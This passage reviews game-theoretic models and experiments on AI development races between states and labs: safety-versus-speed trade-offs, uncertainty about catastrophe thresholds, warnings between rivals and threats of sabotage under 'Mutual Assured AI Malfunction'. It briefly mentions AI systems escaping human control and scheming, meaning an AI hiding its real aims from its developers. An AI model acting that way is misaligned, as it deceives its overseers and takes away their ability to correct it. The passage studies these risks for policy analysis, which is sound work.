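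Each team starts with a random capability between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works. If the AI doesn't work, it causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the rival. At an enmity of 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

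Suppose two teams know each other's capability and one is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can win only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ. Winning that way is worth about s − Δ to the follower, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. The follower gives up if (1 − e)s is at least s − Δ, which means s is at most Δ/e. The leader therefore chooses a safety level of Δ/e, or full safety if its lead is greater than e.

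At an enmity of 1, a leader that is 0.9 ahead accepts a 10% chance of disaster. If its lead shrinks to 0.3, it accepts a 70% chance. The capability explanation predicts this.

Fear still matters in the model because it helps determine enmity. On this scale, enmity is the difference between winning and losing divided by the difference between winning and disaster. In the earlier stag hunt between equals, winning was worth 1, losing −1 and catastrophe −9, so enmity would be 2/10, or 0.2. A leader that was 0.1 ahead would then choose a safety level of 50%. If catastrophe were worth −99, enmity would be 0.02, and a leader with the same lead would choose full safety.

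### What rivals know about each other

Armstrong and colleagues also asked whether teams are safer if they know more. For two teams, their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| Enmity | Maximum capability, µ | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
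| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Dropping every precaution adds 1 to a team's score, so cutting corners matters less when µ is large. A team that knows only its own capability cuts corners if it is weak, and a reckless team can win only if its rival is weak too. When everyone knows both capabilities, the leader cuts corners whenever its rival is close, even if both teams are strong, so knowing more increases the danger when µ is 2.

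The last row is an exception. A leader that knows it is 0.5 ahead can be fully safe. A team that knows only its own capability would need 1.5 to feel secure enough for full safety, and no team has that much.

In this model, teams are never worse off for knowing nothing, even about themselves. Armstrong and colleagues thought AI researchers in 2013 were close to that level of ignorance, because the researchers knew their own resources but not how hard AI would be to build or which approach would work. It would be hard to say the same of companies that now compare each new model with their rivals'.

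More competitors also make the public race more dangerous. With five teams instead of two, the 42% in the first row becomes 67%.

### A laggard with a chance of winning

In this model, the follower never wins when both sides' capabilities are public, so its own recklessness never causes a disaster. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) give the trailing state a chance of winning in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a draft they call preliminary.

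In their model, two states gradually learn about a technology. At the third and highest level of knowledge, it is safe and certain to work. Before reaching that level, a state can wait or deploy what it has. Its most powerful version is the most likely both to win the race and to cause a disaster. An older version is weaker but safer, because the state understands it better.

In one example, the most powerful version a state has carries an 11% risk of disaster each time the state deploys it, and the version one step below carries a 1% risk. A laggard at the first level has no older version, so it must accept the 11% risk to deploy anything. If it reaches the second level, it can deploy the first-level version at a risk of 1%. A close race can therefore be safer than one with a clear leader, the opposite of what Armstrong and colleagues found for rivals who know each other's capabilities.

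The laggard takes this gamble only if it strongly dislikes losing and its technology has a fair chance of winning. If either condition fails, it waits, and the race becomes more dangerous when the laggard catches up. A wider gap can therefore increase or reduce the danger, but greater enmity never reduces it.

Stafford and colleagues also describe how safety research can backfire. In another example, enmity is 0.3 and one state starts a level ahead. If the most powerful version carries a 21% risk, both states wait or fall back on an older one. If researchers reduce that risk to 16%, both states deploy their most powerful versions at once, and the overall chance of disaster in the model rises from about 4% to about 17%. The gap is the same in both cases, so fear of the 21% risk had been holding the states back.

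### When openness lowers the risk

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, keep most of the set-up of *Racing to the Precipice* but let luck affect who wins. A state's chance of winning is

1 / (1 + exp(−m × its lead in score)),

where m is the decisiveness of the race. Suppose two states are equally capable and one cuts its safety by 0.1. Its chance of winning rises from 50% to 62% if m is 5, and to 88% if m is 20. As m grows without limit, luck disappears and the higher score always wins.

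Rivals are more tempted to cut corners in a decisive race, where luck plays little part in who wins, so decisive races are usually more dangerous. Whether openness about their positions helps also depends on how decisive the race is. Rivals compete less if they discover that they are far apart, but harder if they discover that they are close. When luck plays a large part, even close rivals gain little from cutting corners, and openness lowers the overall risk.

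In the paper's main example, enmity is 0.9 and µ is 1.44. If luck plays no part, the chance of disaster is about 49% under the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues, whether capabilities are public or private. If luck plays a part, openness is safer as long as cutting safety by 0.1 raises the chance of winning to less than about 65% for a state level with its rival. Above that threshold, which corresponds to an m of 6, secrecy is safer.

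Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that openness is most useful early in research, when nobody knows which efforts will succeed. They give the atomic bomb as an example. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from 1 pound to 44 tons, and scientists in several countries were still publishing their results. By 1942 the estimates were much firmer, and the American project put speed ahead of safety. But the United States had also entered the war in December 1941, which would have made it hurry anyway.

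Their Cold War cases are mixed evidence too. In October 1957 Khrushchev claimed his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead and would have hundreds of missiles as early as 1959, and the United States rushed to build its own. By 1961 the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues blame secrecy for the rush. Yet most of the American build-up came after officials learned the true numbers in 1961, and the arsenal grew to more than 1,000 missiles by 1965.

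The launch of the satellite Sputnik, also in October 1957, illustrates the opposite danger. President Eisenhower had given the American satellite programme low priority, but he sped it up after the Soviet launch showed everyone where the rivals stood. The first American satellite followed four months later. This is good evidence that a close race makes governments move faster, but weaker evidence that it makes them accept a catastrophic risk, since a failed satellite launch endangered few people.

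A project does not necessarily become more careful when its rival disappears, perhaps because large projects develop their own momentum. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite Ellsberg's observation that the Manhattan Project kept taking unnecessary risks even after Germany's defeat had become obvious. Albert Einstein said in 1947 that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one. If everyone had reasoned as he did, the project should have become more careful once Germany was no longer a serious competitor.

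### Fear and the gap in one model

Roussel and colleagues combine fear with a capability gap in a preprint from May 2026, which has not undergone peer review. Two states each choose whether to race or to pause. Their choices depend on four quantities:

- Δ, the capability gap, which is 0 when the states are equal.
- W, the winner's advantage, or how much better it is to come first safely than to have a rival come first safely. At the maximum of 1, the loser gets nothing.
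- C, the loss from an uncontrolled superintelligence, as a multiple of the prize for winning safely.
- σ, the uncertainty about whether a more capable state will win. It is the inverse of decisiveness, so a σ of 0.1 corresponds to an m of 10.

A state that races and wins has a 15% chance of losing control of its system, while one that pauses and wins is perfectly safe. Racing also gives a state a capability boost of 0.15 over a rival that pauses.

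The model has four possible outcomes. "Trust" and "Safe Harmony" were described earlier. In "Preemption", both states race, and in "Subversion", the leader pauses while the laggard races.

Let r be the risk a racer takes, and P a state's chance of winning if both make the same choice. For the leader, P is 1 / (1 + exp(−Δ/σ)), and the laggard has the remaining chance. A state will join a rival's pause if

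C > (W/r)(1 − exp(−r/σ))(1 − P) − 1,

and will pause even while its rival races if

C > W((1 − r)/r)(exp(r/σ) − 1)(1 − P) − 1.

With a risk of 15%, a winner's advantage of 1 and an uncertainty of 0.1, the right-hand sides become 5.18(1 − P) − 1 and 19.73(1 − P) − 1. The thresholds are then:

| | Either of two equals | Leader, gap of 0.2 | Laggard, gap of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of winning if both make the same choice | 50% | 88% | 12% |
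| Loss above which it joins a pause | 1.6 | Any loss | 3.6 |
| Loss above which it pauses alone | 8.9 | 1.35 | 16.4 |

The leader needs only a little fear of a catastrophe to pause, because it will probably win anyway. The laggard needs much more, because racing while the leader pauses closes 0.15 of the 0.2 gap and raises its chance of winning from 12% to 38%.

Suppose both states think a catastrophe would be three times as bad as winning would be good. If neither is ahead, they face a trust problem, because 3 falls between 1.6 and 8.9, the range in which equal rivals face one. If one is 0.2 ahead, the leader pauses and the other races. Their fear is the same in both cases, so the gap alone explains the difference.

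Now suppose both states put the loss from a catastrophe at 5 instead of 3. Equally matched states still have to trust each other to pause, but with a capability gap of 0.2, both pause without needing trust. The leader would pause whatever the laggard did, and the laggard, which kept racing at a loss of 3, now prefers to pause too. In this model, fear and capability act together to produce restraint, because the gap determines how much fear is enough.

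A laggard that races wins 38% of the time and loses control in 15% of those wins, so the chance of catastrophe is about 6%. The chance is higher, at 15%, when two equally matched rivals don't trust each other and both race.

The other two quantities also change how much fear the states need for restraint. If uncertainty is 0.2 instead of 0.1, the thresholds for equal rivals fall from 1.6 and 8.9 to about 0.8 and 2.2, because racing is less likely to decide the result. If instead the loser keeps half the value of the prize, the thresholds fall to 0.3 and 3.9. Fearon's argument that a nuclear-armed loser would keep its independence is therefore a reason to expect restraint at lower levels of fear.

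### What changes if the assumptions do

The model uses one number for both the danger of racing and the speed gained from it. At a risk of 15%, a racer gains 0.15 of capability, and at 30% it gains 0.30. That makes sense if a state raises the risk by skipping more tests. It makes less sense if scientists simply discover that the technology is more dangerous than they had thought, because the discovery would not make anyone faster. For equal rivals, the thresholds depend heavily on which of these is true:

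| Risk taken by a racer | Joins a pause, speed rising with risk | Pauses alone, speed rising with risk | Joins a pause, speed fixed | Pauses alone, speed fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.9 | 5.2 | 6.8 | 32.1 |
| 15% | 1.6 | 8.9 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 30% | 0.6 | 21.3 | 0.3 | 3.1 |

Raising the risk from 15% to 30% makes a state far less willing to pause alone if speed rises with risk, because a racing rival would leave it further behind, but far more willing if speed stays fixed. Better evidence of danger should therefore strengthen restraint more than the original formulas imply. But a state that thinks the risk is only 5% would pause alone only if it feared an enormous loss.

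A state that "pauses" in the model still develops superintelligence, but more slowly and with complete safety, so one side eventually wins the prize even if both pause. A lasting moratorium would be harder to accept than this kind of pause. If nobody else were building superintelligence, a state that broke the moratorium would be sure to win, whatever the gap between the rivals. The earlier break-even formula would then apply, giving a threshold of 5.7 times the prize at a 15% risk. If the state valued the existing world at half the prize instead of zero, the threshold would be 2.3 times the prize.

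The model also assumes that each state chooses only once, whereas a real leader could watch the laggard and change its mind. At a perceived loss of 3, a leader that is 0.2 ahead pauses alone, but if the laggard narrows the gap to 0.13, the leader prefers to resume and both race. So a leader's pause may last only until its rival has partly caught up. A laggard that foresees this has less to gain by racing, which could make it more willing to join the pause. The repeated game of Abraham and colleagues gives some support to this possibility, although the countries in their game are equally capable.

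The single round also ends when one state succeeds. Emery-Xu and colleagues consider races in which the loser's tests can also cause a disaster. Each state's precautions then partly benefit its rival, so both states invest less in safety and the risk rises.

Roussel and colleagues assume that both states agree on how bad a catastrophe would be. Suppose instead that one of two equally matched states thinks the loss would be ten times the prize, while the other thinks it would be no larger than the prize. The first pauses and the second races. They differ only in how much they fear a catastrophe, but an observer might conclude that the second was behind and trying to catch up. The first state's restraint achieves little, because the second wins 82% of the time and the chance of catastrophe falls only from 15% to 12%.

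A state that fears disaster may not hold back at all if it can choose any level of safety. In a version of Emery-Xu and colleagues' model where states differ in how bad they consider a disaster, a state that takes disaster seriously lowers its own safety when it races against one that does not. Polborn similarly finds that stricter developers loosen their restrictions to match the boldest.

States can also misjudge the gap. Suppose two equal states both think a catastrophe would be three times as bad as winning would be good. If each mistakenly believes it is 0.2 ahead, each pauses, whatever it expects the other to do, but if each believes it is 0.2 behind, both race. In the late 1950s, American officials wrongly believed they were behind the Soviet Union in missiles. A government that exaggerates a rival's progress to win support for its own AI programme could lock both sides into a race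 they might have avoided.

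## What uncertainty about the worst outcomes does to caution

Governments can misjudge an AI catastrophe as badly as they misjudge each other's progress. They may be unsure how likely it is, how bad it would be, at what point in development the danger begins, or what their rivals believe about these questions. These four uncertainties affect caution in different ways, so a government in doubt will not necessarily hold back.

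### How bad a catastrophe could be

Very unlikely outcomes can dominate a decision if they are bad enough. Suppose each disaster on a list is ten times as bad as the one before it. If each is 100 times less likely, the expected losses are 1, 0.1, 0.01 and so on, which add up to about 1.1. If each is only five times less likely, the expected losses are 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and the total grows without limit. A probability distribution has a fat tail when the likelihood of extreme outcomes falls only slowly as they get worse.

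The best-known argument about fat tails is the "dismal theorem" of Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*. It concerns how much people today should give up to guarantee one more unit of consumption to people living about two centuries from now. The reasoning has four steps:

1. An extra unit is worth more to someone poorer. With the degree of risk aversion Weitzman considers plausible, it is worth 100 times as much to people who have a tenth of today's consumption, and 10,000 times as much to people who have a hundredth.
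2. If economic growth follows a bell curve and everyone knows how wide the curve is, ruinous futures become unlikely faster than the extra unit becomes valuable. The average value of the extra unit is then finite.
3. Nobody knows how wide the curve is, so people must estimate it from a limited record. This fattens the tail. An outcome five standard deviations below average has a chance of about 1 in 3.5 million if the width is known, but about 1 in 3,700 if people have estimated it from ten observations.
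4. In this fatter tail, the extra unit eventually gains value faster than ruin becomes unlikely. The average is then infinite, and a longer record does not change this as long as it is finite.

Weitzman avoids an infinite price by setting a floor below which consumption cannot fall, based on how much a society would pay to reduce the risk of its own destruction. If the value placed on survival is 100 times a year's consumption, the floor is about 1% of today's level. If it is 1,000 times, the floor is about 0.1%, and an extra unit of consumption is worth about 100 times as much there as at the higher floor. The price is then finite, but it depends on the value placed on survival, which nobody knows how to choose.

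Nordhaus (2010) objected in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* that the theorem needs special assumptions. The tail must be very fat or people must be very averse to risk, and zero consumption must be infinitely bad. A society that thought zero consumption was infinitely bad would spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid, however small the chance of a hit. Nordhaus also looked at past collapses in consumption and found that their tail did not seem fat enough for the theorem to apply. Weitzman (2011) later wrote that he was far more committed to the basic ideas than to the technicalities.

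Nordhaus's other objection matters more for an AI race. The theorem contains no policies, so it cannot show that one policy is better than another. If nobody could stop the largest asteroids, the damage they might do would be irrelevant to the choice of policy, however fat the tail. Similarly, under the cancellation effect, a catastrophe that a rival is certain to risk anyway does not affect the choice between leading and following.

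Suppose officials think an AI catastrophe would be 10,000 times as bad as winning the race would be good. If stopping their own project would lower the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points, stopping is worth ten times the prize. If stopping would raise the risk by the same amount, because the rival is less careful, racing is worth ten times the prize, before counting the prize itself. If stopping would not change the risk, the size of the catastrophe gives them no reason to stop or to race. The possibility of extreme harm therefore makes officials' beliefs about the effect of stopping matter more, and it can make a government more reckless if it trusts only its own engineers.

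Some officials may also see a fat tail in the risks of restraint. If they fear that the winner of the race could rule the world forever, the harm from losing has no obvious limit either. Taken literally, the calculation then gives both racing and restraint an infinite expected loss, so it can't rank them.

### Where the danger begins

Laboratory experiments offer some evidence about how people behave when they share a danger. *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues, 2008) describes a game played by students in groups of six, each starting with €40. In each of ten rounds, a player could pay €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund. If the fund reached €120, everyone kept what they had left. If it fell short, they lost all of it with a probability of 90%, 50% or 10%, depending on the version of the game.

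Five of the ten groups reached the target when the risk was 90%, one did at 50%, and none did at 10%. Players who shared the cost equally would each pay €20 and keep €20. If nobody paid, each could expect to keep €4 at a risk of 90%, €20 at 50% and €36 at 10%. The groups facing a 10% risk were therefore right not to pay. At 90% everyone would have gained from reaching the target, yet half the groups failed. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Strategic Behavior in a Collective-Risk Dilemma* points out that most groups in the experiment narrowly missed the target, which is the worst result because the players have paid and may still lose what they have left.

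Fear of a likely loss clearly increased the players' contributions. But they knew the exact probability of the loss and the exact amount that would prevent it, whereas nobody knows how capable an AI system can become before its developers lose control of it.

Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested how players behave when they don't know where the danger begins. They put 400 students in Magdeburg, Germany, into groups of ten. Each player had €11 to buy chips for the group and a separate €20 to cover losses. A player could buy ten chips at €0.10 each and ten more at €1 each, and every chip paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group bought too few chips, every player lost money. Players announced what they planned to contribute before they decided, but the announcements weren't binding.

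They repeated the game with narrower ranges for the number of chips needed, as Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) describe in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*. The results of both experiments were:

| Loss per player | Chips needed | Groups certain to avoid the loss |
|---|---|---|
| €15 | 150 | 8 of 10 |
| €10 to €20 | 150 | 10 of 10 |
| €15 | 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 |
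| €15 | 140 to 160 | 0 of 10 |
| €15 | 135 to 165 | 0 of 10 |
| €15 | 100 to 200 | 0 of 10 |
| €10 to €20 | 100 to 200 | 0 of 10 |

Uncertainty about the size of the loss did not harm cooperation, but uncertainty about the threshold ruined it. The difference comes from how much a player gains by buying one more chip. If the group needs exactly 150 chips and has 149, the last chip saves its buyer €15. If the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, one more chip reduces the chance of the loss by one percentage point, which is worth €0.15 to the buyer. Every chip also pays each player €0.05, so the buyer gets back only €0.20 of the €1 the chip costs. No individual therefore has a reason to buy it, even though the group should, because the ten players together would gain €2.

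Narrowing the range makes each chip more valuable. If the threshold lies between 145 and 155, a chip within that range is worth €1.55 to its buyer, which is more than it costs. If the range is 140 to 160, the chip is worth only €0.80, which is less than it costs. A chip is worth exactly what it costs when the range is about 15.8 chips wide, and the groups behaved much as this predicts. Even when the range was narrower than that, only four groups in ten bought enough chips to be safe, though the other six had at least a 30% chance of escaping the loss.

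Players also broke their pledges more often when the threshold was uncertain. When they knew the threshold, 98% contributed at least as much as they had pledged, but only 18% did so when the range was 100 to 200. Groups facing that range still bought about 77 chips on average, although a purely selfish player would have bought none. Fear of an uncertain threshold therefore had some effect, but it didn't produce enough restraint to prevent the loss.

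The results suggest that two governments could agree more easily on a limit to AI development if scientists could show that systems beyond a certain capability escape control. The same experiments imply that better estimates of the damage would not help much if everybody already considers it unacceptable. The findings on nuclear winter, for example, made a war that both superpowers already dreaded look even worse, but did little to slow the growth of their arsenals.

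But these games had no prize for defecting first. A player who bought fewer chips saved a few euros and gained no power over the others. With the threshold known to be 150, a player who bought nothing while the others bought 15 chips each would save €6 and lose €15.75. A prize of €10 for whoever bought the fewest chips would make that worthwhile. The experiments probably exaggerate how well rivals in an AI race would cooperate, although two governments that can watch each other for years have some advantages over ten anonymous students who play once.

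### The bomb and the atmosphere

The Manhattan Project faced a possible global catastrophe that nobody had experienced. In 1942 Edward Teller suggested that the heat of an atomic explosion might fuse nitrogen nuclei in the air. The fusion would release more heat and might spread through the whole atmosphere. Hans Bethe soon concluded that this would not happen.

Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the physics in a Los Alamos report dated 1946, the year after the first test. They compared the energy that fusion would add to a region of hot air with the energy the air would lose as radiation. Even with assumptions that favoured ignition, the air would lose more energy than it gained at every temperature they considered, so the reaction would die out. They still recommended further work, because the argument was complicated and some of the necessary measurements did not yet exist.

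Arthur Compton's supposed limit of three in a million is much less reliable than this calculation. The novelist Pearl Buck published it in 1959, 17 years after the events, after interviewing him. In his 1956 memoir, Compton gives no such figure and recalls insisting on a firm conclusion that the bomb could not explode the air or the sea. The Los Alamos report compares energy gains and losses without calculating a probability, and Bethe later denied that there had ever been any chance of ignition. Compton may have used the number to mean "practically none", or Buck may have misunderstood him.

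The Trinity test went ahead in July 1945 because the physicists believed they had ruled out the bomb igniting the atmosphere, so it isn't a case of leaders accepting a small risk of destroying the world in order to win. The evening before, Enrico Fermi offered to take bets on whether the atmosphere would ignite, which irritated General Leslie Groves, the project's director.

Their confidence depended on the calculation being right. When a calculated risk is tiny, most of the remaining danger lies in the possibility that the calculation is wrong, and nuclear physicists did make serious mistakes. In 1954 an American hydrogen bomb exploded with about two and a half times the expected force because its designers had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would hardly react. Suppose there had been one chance in a thousand of a similar mistake in the work on the atmosphere, and one chance in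 a hundred that such a mistake hid a real danger. The risk would have been ten in a million, more than three times the limit that Buck attributed to Compton.

The episode suggests that fear of a catastrophe can make people in a race stop and check. But a few physicists could do that check while everyone else kept working, and they could use established laws to compare two amounts of energy. AI researchers have no theory from which they could calculate whether a new system will escape control, and a developer that spends months on testing might lose its lead.

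### What researchers believe about the probability

Researchers' estimates of the risk from AI are opinions, and they differ enormously. The 15% that Roussel and colleagues use in their model rests partly on a survey that AI Impacts, a research group, ran in late 2023. It received 2,778 replies from people who had published at leading AI conferences, about 15% of those it had invited. Different groups of respondents answered differently worded questions:

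| What respondents gave a probability for | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems causing the same outcome | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances causing the same outcome within the next 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |

The second question covers only one way the disaster in the first could happen, so its answers should be lower, but they are higher. Mentioning loss of control may have helped people imagine it, and either way the figures are not precise measurements. Roussel and colleagues report a figure of 31% from earlier surveys that asked about the wider category of "bad or extremely bad" outcomes. The 2023 answers also predate about three years of rapid progress, so researchers may now think differently.

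The means are much higher than the medians because a minority gave very high probabilities. For an official who thinks a catastrophe would be nine times as bad as winning would be good, the break-even risk is 10%. That official would race based on the median answer to the first question but hold back based on the mean. Someone who had already decided could cite a respectable figure to support either choice.

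For a single decision at one moment, only the average probability matters. A risk that is equally likely to be 2% or 28% has the same expected harm as one that is certainly 15%. But if the official can find out which it is, uncertainty becomes a reason to wait. A standard result in the theory of investment is that uncertainty favours delay when a mistake can't be undone. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* starts from this result and argues that a race destroys the value of waiting.

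Uncertainty about the danger justifies waiting when the leader is far ahead, but building now when the rival is close. Suppose a leading government thinks a catastrophe would be four times as bad as winning would be good, and that the risk is equally likely to be 2% or 28%. Building now is worth 0.25 of the prize. If a year of research would reveal the true risk, and both sides would give up the project if it were 28%, waiting is worth 0.45. But the rival might build during that year. If losing would be as bad as winning would be good, the leader should wait only if the chance of the rival building that year is below about 10%.

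### The less worried side

When two governments estimate the same danger differently, the lower estimate can lead both to race. In the LessWrong game, a government that puts the risk below 10% races, and a more worried rival races too if it knows this. Two governments whose scientists estimate the risk at 24% and 6% would both race.

If the two governments pooled their evidence and settled on the average of 15%, both would prefer a mutual halt, even if neither became more averse to catastrophe or changed how much it valued winning. Polborn finds that the boldest competitor sets the level of risk for everyone, and here one government is bolder only because its scientists are more reassuring.

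Even two equally worried governments may race if each doubts that the other is worried. Suppose both put the risk at 15%, but each thinks there is a 40% chance that its rival puts the risk below 10%. Each then thinks the other is at most 60% likely to halt. At this level of risk, a government needs to be 63% confident that its rival will halt before it will do so itself, so both race. They could both halt if each told the other its true estimate and was believed.

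Having more competitors makes an optimistic mistake more likely. Suppose a new system is too dangerous to release, and each company that could release it has an independent 10% chance of wrongly concluding that it is safe. The chance of a release is 10% with one company, 19% with two and 41% with five. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this problem the unilateralist's curse in 2016. When several people can each take an action that affects everyone, and each judges it separately, the most optimistic person determines whether it happens, so it happens more often than it should.

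The curse can arise even if all five companies sincerely want what is best for the world. They read much of the same research, so their mistakes would probably not be fully independent, which would reduce the effect. If they agreed to release the system only when at least three of them thought it safe, the chance of a wrong release would fall from 41% to less than 1%. Competitors would find this rule hard to keep, because a company that considered its system safe would have to let the others block the release.

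### Warnings that a rival doubts

A clear warning could reduce several of these uncertainties. Hurlstone, White and Newell tested this in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (2025). Groups of six played a ten-round game with a target that could be anywhere between $0 and $240. Halfway through, some groups learned that the target lay between $84 and $156, and others that it lay between $108 and $132. Only the warning with the narrower range increased cooperation and made a catastrophe less likely, and it did not do so reliably.

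Those warnings came from the experimenters, whom the players had no reason to suspect. In an AI race, a warning may come from a competitor who would gain if everyone else slowed down. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, examines this problem with two rival labs. Each has a private system for detecting danger and must decide whether to start a costly safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other.

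The paper calls one result a hysteresis trap, after the tendency of a system to stay in an earlier state when conditions have changed. In the model, the labs are so afraid of losing their place in the race that they require too high a level of risk before they will act. Even compelling warnings then fail to produce a joint response.

The paper also finds that a lab can damage trust by selecting evidence to make a warning look more severe. For example, suppose a rival thinks a system has a 10% chance of being dangerous, then hears that the system failed a test. The test catches a dangerous system 80% of the time and wrongly flags a safe one 10% of the time. If the rival assumes the lab ran the test once, it should raise its estimate to 47%. If it assumes the lab ran ten independent tests and reported only the worst result, it should raise its estimate to just 15%, because a safe system would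 fail at least one of the ten about 65% of the time.

Suspicion can also undo the pooling of estimates described above. If the government with the 6% estimate thinks its rival reports 24% but really believes 12%, it will average 6% and 12%, get 9%, and keep racing.

A warning is most credible when the rival can nearly verify the evidence for itself. Labs could help by agreeing in advance which tests they will run and reporting every result, or by letting outsiders repeat the tests. The paper proposes a way to score warnings, based on a published safety case for scheming. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe, and scheming means that an AI hides its real aims from its developers.

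A rival that is far behind in capability may be unable to check a leader's warning and may dismiss it as a trick. A nearly level rival can check the warning but, if the models of close races are right, is also the most tempted to cut corners. If the leader waits until its rival can confirm the danger, neither may have enough of a lead to slow down alone.

An accident that everyone can see would be harder to dismiss as propaganda. But Tan predicts in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that such "warning shots" will fail to slow the race, because the winner would still take everything. In his model, the decision to race doesn't depend on how much damage a catastrophe would do, but it still depends on how likely the system is to work safely. An accident could therefore slow the race if it made people think their next system was less likely to work safely.

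## Threats to sabotage a rival's dangerous project

A government can ignore a rival's warning more easily than it can ignore a threat. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) predicts that states will threaten any rival that races for superintelligence, and calls the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Under MAIM, a state that makes an aggressive bid for AI dominance must expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeds.

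A shared accident is a poor deterrent because it offers no assurance to a state that holds back. MAIM would supply both the threat and the assurance, since rivals would disrupt a project that raced ahead and leave a cautious one alone. The argument has four premises:

1. A rival's project endangers a state whether the rival loses control of the superintelligence or keeps it.
2. The state can see the project coming in time to act.
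3. The state is able and willing to disrupt the project.
4. The developer knows this and holds back.

The paper predicts that states will behave like this and recommends that they stabilize the standoff through talks about limits, inspections and graduated responses. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, judges the prediction and the recommendation separately, since a standoff could be likely without being desirable.

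### Two fears in one premise

A state may fear that its rival will lose control of a superintelligence, which would be a catastrophe for both. It may also fear that the rival will keep control and dominate everyone else. Events that calm one of these fears can leave the other unchanged or make it worse:

| Event | Fear that the rival loses control | Fear that the rival succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| The rival shows that its system is safe | Falls | Rises |
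| The rival gets further ahead | Changes little | Rises |
| The worried state steals a copy of the system | Stays the same or rises | Falls |
| Sabotage delays the rival by a few months | Falls only if someone uses the time for safety work | Falls if the worried state catches up |

A commenter who defends the paper in a reply to Wildeford and Delaney's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* argues that states have a reason to sabotage a project if the capability gap is large or if they see a high risk of lost control. The commenter adds that stealing a rival's model is arguably a form of sabotage, because it narrows the gap. Stealing the model makes sense only as a response to fear of defeat, since a second copy of a system that nobody can control would make nobody safer.

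A threat of sabotage based on fear of both an accident and an attack is harder for a developer to escape, but it gives less assurance that complying will prevent sabotage. Making the system safer reduces the risk of an accident but leaves the developer better able to use it as a weapon, so the developer can satisfy its rival only by stopping or by sharing what it builds.

A rough calculation with the payoffs of the LessWrong game suggests that a state with only one of these fears could still gain from sabotage, but would accept less risk of war. In the game, a catastrophe lowers a state's payoff by 9 and losing the race lowers it by 1. Suppose the rival's system carries a 20% risk of catastrophe, sabotage has an even chance of stopping it, and a war would be as bad as a catastrophe. A state with both fears would gain from sabotage if the added risk of war were below about 14%. The limit would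 be 10% if the state feared only a catastrophe, and about 6% if it feared only losing the race because everyone knew that the system would stay under control.

Either fear could therefore support a threat, though a less credible one. But if losing the race were as bad as a catastrophe, fear of defeat alone would raise the limit to 50%, and the danger of losing control would not raise it further.

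In practice, relative power seems to drive threats of sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, point out that a reckless project would alarm even a country's allies, since a loss of control would threaten them too. Yet it is hard to imagine Britain threatening to sabotage an American laboratory, although it would be as exposed to a loss of control as China. By contrast, Hendrycks and Khoja write that Russia might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their models. States also sabotage each other for advantage in Root's model.

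A state that sabotaged a rival's project mainly because it feared losing control of AI would presumably restrain its own developers too. Delaney expects that if China were worried enough to sabotage American projects, it would probably accept limits on its own, which would make it easier for the United States to slow down. If China kept racing while sabotaging American projects, its motive would more likely be to win.

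### Where to draw the line

A conditional threat needs a trigger that both sides can recognise. *Refining MAIM* (2025), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned about superintelligence, lists seven conditions for deterrence. Three of them concern the red line, meaning the act that triggers a response. A developer must be unable to reach the forbidden goal without crossing the line, the rival must be able to monitor it, and each side must be able to explain it to the other.

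Hendrycks suggests drawing the line at an "intelligence recursion", in which thousands of AI systems carry out AI research without human researchers. This line addresses both fears, because a recursion could turn a small lead into a huge one and would leave people with little oversight. MIRI objects that this is about as late as the line could be drawn, when the developer may be only a short step from a decisive weapon.

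A developer could also approach the line gradually, a tactic that strategists call salami slicing. If a company automated another 5% of its research every three months, it would take five years to automate all of it, and no single step would look like a reason to risk a war.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence can work without a precise line. American generals have indicated that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and nobody has tested how destructive it would have to be. Delaney gives the example of Russian aircraft near NATO territory. Russia doesn't know exactly what would make a NATO country shoot one down, but it would probably be bolder if it knew none ever would.

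These examples show that a vague threat can have some effect, though a country may refrain from an attack for many other reasons. Uncertainty about the threshold ruined cooperation in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments, but the students in them faced an impersonal threshold. A rival government could answer a small violation with a small penalty and explain what it objected to. Hendrycks and Khoja rely on such early responses to clarify the threshold where talks have failed to do so.

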